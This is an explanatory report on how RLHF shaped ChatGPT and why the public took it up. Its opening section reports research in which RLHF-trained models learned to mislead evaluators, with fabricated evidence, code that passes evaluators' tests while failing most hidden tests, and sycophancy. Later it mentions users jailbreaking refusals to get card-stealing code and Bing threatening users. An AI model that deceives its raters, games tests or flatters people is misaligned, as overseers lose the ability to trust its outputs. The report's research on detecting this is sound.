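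Before RLHF, the reading model's arguments sometimes started out supporting one option and ended up supporting the other. After RLHF, they were more consistent, and the made-up evidence in them was more believable. An evaluator cited the invented statistics in one answer about academic publishing as a reason to agree with it. The programming model wrote more tangled code with fewer separate functions after RLHF, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. In one case, its program passed all of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full test set. The earlier model's program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

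Evaluators spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't trying less hard. The experiment is limited as evidence about ChatGPT because the models were small, the evaluators worked under time pressure, and the programming reward didn't come from rankings. But OpenAI's labelers also had to judge answers they couldn't fully check, and the reading results show that ordinary preference data can be enough to produce the problem.

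### Whether better supervision can repair this

Arguably, these faults come from the data and the supervision, not from RLHF itself. An experiment by Wen's team, in which PPO made the models better at whatever the reward measured, supports this. When the team rewarded models for actual correctness, accuracy improved and the models' wrong answers misled people far less often.

OpenAI used human rankings because most requests had no answer key, so how well better supervision works depends on which flaws raters can recognize. They can recognize a bloated answer or a needless hedge once someone points it out, so new comparisons can correct the reward. If they can't tell that an answer is wrong, more comparisons will repeat the mistake.

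The Community Alignment results suggest that choosing raters differently probably helps with sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues also propose combining several people's judgments. Giving raters more time may not be enough. In Wen's experiment, people judged arguments without a time limit, yet the model trained on their judgments still became much better at misleading people who had three minutes.

Another approach is to give raters help from a model that criticizes the answer, or from two models that debate it. This could reveal mistakes a person would miss, but Wen and colleagues note that most studies of such help don't test it on subtle, misleading errors. They tested an automatic detector that reads a model's internal activations. It worked well on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but was little better than guessing on their own model.

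Written principles can improve the reward without new human data. When Sharma's team put a request for truthful answers at the start of the conversations that Claude 2's reward model scored, the model selected less sycophantic responses. Without that request, the response it chose from 4,096 attempts meant to be sycophantic was still sycophantic about 75% of the time on the most difficult misconceptions, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge.

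Principles can also cause the fault they are meant to prevent. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values that seemed likely to make an AI judge favor sycophancy, including empathy, supportiveness and social harmony. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with judges whose written criteria either emphasized or played down these values. Emphasizing them raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points. Randomly chosen values raised it in some cases and lowered it in others, so developers can't assume that a well-intended principle will make a model more honest.

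## Why the public took up ChatGPT and not its predecessors

ChatGPT gained a million users in its first five days, although OpenAI had been offering models that followed instructions for almost two years. Unlike the earlier models, ChatGPT was free and had a chat window, and an ordinary user would notice these differences sooner than the effects of RLHF. They may help explain its popularity, which is often taken as proof of what RLHF can do.

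### A launch with low expectations

OpenAI put its first instruction-following model on the API in January 2021 as a beta (trial) version. On January 27, 2022, it made the InstructGPT models the default for API customers. Fortune (2022) reported that OpenAI did this because the new models were much less likely than GPT-3 to go badly wrong, and that beta customers much preferred them. Text-davinci-002, built on a GPT-3.5 base model, followed in March. OpenAI released text-davinci-003 on November 28 and ChatGPT on November 30.

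OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a free "research preview" for collecting feedback, and ran a contest in which users could win up to $500 in API credits for sending it in. Sam Altman, the chief executive, called it "an early demo of what's possible" in a Twitter thread that Willison (2025) quotes. Many employees didn't notice the launch, according to a report quoted by Willison (2023). Others bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000.

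John Schulman, who led the work on ChatGPT, explained the low expectations to Kara Manke of UC Berkeley. GPT-4 had already finished training, so OpenAI's staff were comparing ChatGPT with a much stronger model that the public hadn't seen. Some 30 or 40 friends and relatives had tried the chatbot and liked it, but "no one really raved about it".

In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023), a set of interviews for MIT Technology Review, four of the people behind ChatGPT said its reception had surprised them. Jan Leike said of its spread, "we don't understand". Liam Fedus, a scientist on the project, had gained some confidence from the private beta, but he knew that many earlier general-purpose chatbots had failed.

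### Counting the users

The best-known user numbers count different things:

| Date | Users | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|
| December 5, 2022 | 1 million | Registered users |
| January 2023 | About 100 million | Monthly users, by an outside estimate |
| November 2023 | 100 million | Weekly users |
| August 2024 | 200 million | Weekly users |
| End of March 2025 | 500 million | Weekly users |
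| Early August 2025 | About 700 million | Weekly users |
| February 2026 | 900 million | Weekly users |
| September 2026 | 1.2 billion | Weekly users |

*출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성* (문, 2026) gives the weekly user figures for 2023 and 2024. Willison (2025) quotes the two 2025 figures from Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT. CTV News gives the February 2026 figure, and ПРАЙМ's *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026) gives the latest.

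The figures for January and November 2023 look equal, but the first counts monthly users and the second counts weekly users, so use probably grew a lot between them. Someone who tried ChatGPT once in January counted as a monthly user for January, but as a weekly user in only one of its weeks. If 100 million people had each used it in one week out of four, the weekly count would have averaged 25 million.

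The January estimate came from analysts at the bank UBS, who used web traffic data. In early 2023, Forbes' *THE AI ERA BEGINS RIGHT NOW* put the number of users at only "5 million-plus". OpenAI had published neither figure, and they differ too widely to give much confidence in either. OpenAI certainly could not meet demand. Forbes reported that it was still turning people away the day after a two-hour outage and had moved some of the load to the supercomputer it used for training.

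Only the first few months of growth say much about the original model's appeal, because OpenAI later replaced that model and added many features.

### What people could already use

A feature that was available for months without attracting the public can't by itself explain ChatGPT's success, though ChatGPT may still have needed it. The table shows where people could already find each feature. It includes two rival chatbots, Meta's BlenderBot 3 and one from the startup Character.AI.

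| Possible reason for ChatGPT's success | Where it was already available | How long before ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Newer base model | text-davinci-002 | 8 months |
| Training on demonstrations and top-rated outputs | InstructGPT models on the API | 10 months as the default |
| Reinforcement learning on rankings | text-davinci-003 | 2 days |
| Training for dialogue | BlenderBot 3, Character.AI | 4 months, 2 months |
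| Free access | BlenderBot 3, Character.AI | 4 months, 2 months |
| A web page instead of an API | OpenAI's Playground | 1 year without a waitlist |
| Answers people wanted to share | GPT-3 | More than 2 years |
| Fewer offensive outputs | InstructGPT models on the API | 10 months as the default |

The new base model accounts for most of the improvement on tests of knowledge and reasoning, but developers could use it for eight months without comparable public excitement. Leike likewise told Heaven that ChatGPT was not fundamentally more capable than what OpenAI already had. But most of the public had never tried text-davinci-002, so ChatGPT's launch showed them more than two years of progress at once, and the improvement seemed sudden.

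OpenAI's earlier releases don't rule out training on human rankings as a cause of ChatGPT's popularity. Models trained on human feedback had been on sale for months without mass use, but they had learned from demonstrations and top-rated outputs, without reinforcement learning. The first GPT-3.5 model trained with PPO, text-davinci-003, had been out for only two days when ChatGPT launched.

Schulman guessed in May 2024 that putting a "chat wrapper" on text-davinci-003 would have come "decently close" to ChatGPT. OpenAI had released that instruction-following model, also trained with reinforcement learning, shortly before ChatGPT. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it was good at writing and poetry but less accurate than ChatGPT about facts and its own limits. If he was right, GPT-3.5, rankings and a chat window would have been enough for most of the effect, and the specially written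 conversations added some reliability.

### Training for conversation

Fedus gave the conversations more credit. He told Heaven that the team had added some conversational data and adjusted the training process, and that the data had "a big positive impact". He also said ChatGPT and InstructGPT came from the same language model. He presumably meant the later instruction-following models based on GPT-3.5, since the InstructGPT in the 2022 paper was based on GPT-3.

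Conversations also made the labelers' job clearer. Schulman told Patel that the earlier task, roughly to complete a text in a nice or helpful way, confused both the model and the labelers. Given the first half of a complaint to an airline, for example, a labeler could reasonably prefer an output that finishes the letter, improves it or replies for the airline. In a chat, the user is talking to an assistant, and Schulman said people had an intuitive sense of how a helpful robot should behave. He thought this gave the model a more coherent personality and made sensible behavior easier to achieve.

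The idea of a chat assistant came partly from WebGPT, an earlier project of Schulman's in which a model browsed the web to answer questions. People usually have follow-up questions, so he concluded that the next version should be conversational. His team worked on it for most of 2022. They included browsing at first but later gave it less emphasis because the model already knew so much.

A conversation also lets the user try again when an answer isn't what they wanted. Suppose, for illustration, that a first answer satisfies 60% of users and a follow-up message satisfies 60% of the rest. After two tries, 84% are satisfied, although the model is no better at answering either message. ChatGPT users could just say what was wrong with an answer, while API customers had to work out how to change the prompt before running it again.

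At launch, most of this benefit came from the users. Leike said the raters were meant to favor follow-up questions when a request was unclear, but OpenAI admitted that its models usually guessed what the user meant.

OpenAI used conversations for both demonstrations and rankings, so the effects of dialogue training and RLHF can't be separated. However, ChatGPT's habit of saying "As a language model trained by OpenAI" can be traced to the rankings. Leike told Heaven that nobody had explicitly put the phrase into the training, but the raters ranked it highly. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, said the raters had a list of criteria such as truthfulness, and also came to prefer answers in which the model didn't pretend to be something it wasn't.

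### A free page for the public

Even before ChatGPT, people could try OpenAI's models without writing code. In an article about InstructGPT, Scale AI (2022) told readers they could experiment with the models in the Playground. OpenAI had dropped its waitlist in November 2021, and new users got some free credit. ChatGPT also required an account, so signing up was not much easier.

After the free credit ran out, text-davinci-002 cost 2 cents per 1,000 tokens in late 2022. A 50-token question with a 250-token answer therefore cost 0.6 cents. A conversation cost more, because the software had to send the whole exchange again with each new message. For ten exchanges of that length, the bill would have been

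$$300 \times (1 + 2 + \cdots + 10) \times \frac{\$0.02}{1000} = \$0.33$$

One such conversation a day would have cost about $10 a month, a modest price for a business but enough to put off many people who were only curious. The price mattered less for a first try, which the free credit covered.

The larger difference was probably the intended audience. The Playground was a tool for developers, with a blank text box and settings for things like the randomness of the model's output. ChatGPT users typed a message and got a reply. As Heaven points out, OpenAI had not pitched any of the earlier versions to the public.

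OpenAI also organized the work differently, with a small group that it wanted to work like an early-stage startup. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Inside OpenAI*, a few engineers, designers and researchers took over a room with Greg Brockman, the company's president, and began trying out product ideas. They had their own code repository and servers.

Free access still matters to ChatGPT's size. *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) reports about 100 million paying subscribers among 1.2 billion weekly users, so roughly eleven in twelve pay nothing. Advertising now helps fund the free version, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI*.

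### Answers worth passing on

In the days after ChatGPT launched, Schulman saw his Twitter feed fill with screenshots of it. A Reddit forum about it opened the day after the launch. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) attributes ChatGPT's early success at least partly to its spread on Twitter and Reddit, though the paper mentions this as background and doesn't test it.

Striking GPT-3 outputs also circulated in 2020, mostly among people interested in technology. They were harder to appreciate because readers had to know how much of the result came from a clever prompt. ChatGPT screenshots usually showed a plain request and its answer, and anyone who saw one could try a similar request right away.

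Schulman told Manke that people also learned from one another how to use ChatGPT and what to use it for, which attracted more people. The Reddit posts fit this account. Dai and colleagues found that in January 2023, 61% of the posts asking for help wanted guidance on how to use ChatGPT. By November 2025 this had fallen to 26%, while the share complaining that something didn't work as expected had nearly doubled to 32%. Reddit posters are not typical of all users, but many early users evidently needed ideas and found them online.

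Training on human rankings may have contributed more to ChatGPT's popularity than to its test scores. A rhyming poem, like the one text-davinci-003 wrote about winter in New York, is much more fun to share than one that doesn't rhyme, even if the model knows no more than its predecessor. Nobody has measured how much such improvements increased sharing.

### Fewer offensive answers

OpenAI credited RLHF with substantial reductions in harmful and untruthful outputs. But in a footnote to its January 2022 announcement, it said InstructGPT was not significantly better than GPT-3 at avoiding sexual or violent content, insults to protected groups or encouragement of abuse. Both models produced such outputs equally rarely on customers' prompts.

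ChatGPT refused more requests than its predecessors. Agarwal told Heaven that it "automatically learned refusal behavior" from its training on human preferences. Before launch, OpenAI's staff and outside groups tried to break the model, and Agarwal said that GPT-3.5 already produced everything bad they found. OpenAI's limited tests suggested that ChatGPT was somewhat more factual and safe than other models.

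Users soon found ways around the refusals and posted the results, including code for stealing credit card numbers. ChatGPT kept growing anyway, and some of the posts may have made people curious. The refusals probably mattered more to OpenAI than to its users, because a chatbot that insulted people unprovoked might not have stayed online.

Accuracy is a more plausible reason. Schulman suggested to Manke that ChatGPT might have been "slightly above threshold" because it made things up less often. That could explain why a small improvement had a large effect, since people stop using a tool they can't trust. But this was only his impression, and he gave no figures. He thought ChatGPT caught on mainly because it was easier to use than earlier models of similar quality.

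### Other companies' chatbots

Free access to a chatbot does not by itself explain ChatGPT's success, because Meta had already offered it with BlenderBot 3. Meta released BlenderBot 3 in August 2022 as a web page for people in the United States. The chatbot could search the internet, and Meta had fine-tuned it on conversations. Its base model, OPT-175B, was Meta's attempt to match GPT-3. Within days, reporters had got the chatbot to criticize Mark Zuckerberg and to claim that Donald Trump was still president. Many of its replies were short small talk, which gave people little reason to return once the novelty wore off.

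Meta tried again on November 15, two weeks before ChatGPT, with Galactica, a model trained on scientific papers and reference works. Visitors could ask it for a literature review or an encyclopedia article. It invented references and wrote convincing articles on absurd subjects, and Meta took the demonstration down after three days. ChatGPT also made things up, but OpenAI had called it a preview and listed this fault in the launch post. Meta had offered Galactica as a tool for scientists, who need real references, while someone asking ChatGPT for a limerick or a draft email can tolerate more mistakes.

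Google had a strong chatbot, LaMDA, but in 2022 only its employees and a limited group of outside testers could use it. LaMDA had up to 137 billion parameters, and Google had fine-tuned it with crowd workers' ratings of its replies, which the system used to filter and choose among possible answers. Schulman told Patel that LaMDA and Meena, an earlier Google chatbot, seemed more like base models specialized for chat. He said that, judging by the examples in Google's papers, they were for fun uses such as playing a character, not for tasks like reorganizing his code.

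Character.AI did find an audience. Founded by two former Google researchers who had worked on LaMDA, the company opened a free website in September 2022 where people could invent characters and talk to them. A notice reminded users that everything the characters said was made up. Its popularity shows that a chatbot could attract people without OpenAI's methods, but Character.AI stayed far smaller than ChatGPT and was used mainly for entertainment.

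Of these, only ChatGPT combined public access with a base model as strong as GPT-3.5 and was meant to help with almost any request. It was also the only one known to have been trained with reinforcement learning on human rankings. Because it differed from its rivals in so many ways, the comparison can't show which difference mattered most, but it suggests that a free chat page alone wasn't enough to win over the public.

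### Did RLHF research speed up the AI race?

How much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT's success mattered to people who worried that AI was advancing too fast. Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper on the backflipping robot, had developed RLHF at OpenAI as safety research. If RLHF made ChatGPT a success, and ChatGPT set off a race between companies, his work might have made the problem worse. In January 2023 he argued in an online essay that this effect was small, and one critic disputed his argument at length.

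Christiano thought RLHF was not very important commercially. In his view, imitating good examples worked nearly as well, and developers could fix many obvious problems in cruder ways. He believed ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only on good dialogues. He attributed its importance to the gap between what language models could do and what the public thought they could do. He thought that gap would have closed soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out at the latest.

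The critic replied that good dialogues are hard to write and give developers less control than rankings do. With rankings, developers can train a model toward almost any behavior people can recognize, including avoiding statements that embarrass the company. Such statements had been the biggest problem for earlier chatbots. Christiano thought those chatbots had failed mainly because their underlying models were much weaker than GPT-3.5.

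Schulman's later account gives each of them some support. Patel asked him whether outsiders could have built ChatGPT by fine-tuning OpenAI's models themselves. Schulman said they could have come fairly close without reinforcement learning if GPT-3.5 had been available for fine-tuning. But one round of training on human-written answers would not have been enough. People would have had to edit the model's own outputs over several rounds, which he described as looking "a bit more like RL". This suggests that reinforcement learning may have been much easier to replace than repeated human feedback on the model's outputs.

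Christiano and the critic also disagreed about whether someone else would have done the same work. The critic pointed out that when ChatGPT came out, the only other capabilities-focused lab that had set up its own RLHF process was Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded. The critic argued that more companies should have tried if the commercial value had been obvious. Christiano answered that Schulman already specialized in reinforcement learning, had turned to language models after GPT-3's success, and would have done this or something equally good. He thought RLHF would most likely have gone unused only if simpler methods had worked just as well.

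DeepMind, Google's AI lab, is a partial counterexample to the critic's claim. In September 2022 it described but did not release Sparrow, a chatbot trained with reinforcement learning on human judgments. But Geoffrey Irving, one of Sparrow's senior researchers, had worked on RLHF with Christiano at OpenAI, so Sparrow is weak evidence that other labs would have developed the method independently.

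The critic estimated that ChatGPT's effect equaled about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, most of it due to RLHF. Christiano at first called this unreasonable, partly because many other things, such as Codex and GPT-4, also made OpenAI valuable. He said he would probably agree after learning that the critic was assuming total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023, including spending inside large companies, which made $10 billion an increase of 2% to 5%. Another commenter doubted the total and guessed that the major companies would spend about $50 billion combined.

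By the end, they differed mostly about the consequences. Each gave a rough personal estimate of how much later artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at nearly any task) would have arrived if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. Christiano guessed 1 to 4 weeks, and the critic guessed 8 to 16. The critic assumed that much of the new money would go more directly into building such systems and would add to total investment, and also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race between companies.

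The argument reopened in February 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened and insulted some of its users. The critic relied on another commenter's guess that Microsoft had trained it on example conversations without RLHF. If so, he argued, RLHF made the difference between a product a company could sell and one it couldn't. But Microsoft had not disclosed how it trained the chatbot, which also used a newer model than ChatGPT and could search the web, so its behavior can't confidently be attributed to a lack of RLHF. A broader point from the same exchange doesn't depend on that guess. Tests of typical requests had found only a modest difference between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, but such tests rarely measure a chatbot's worst answers, which a company also has to consider before releasing it to millions of people.
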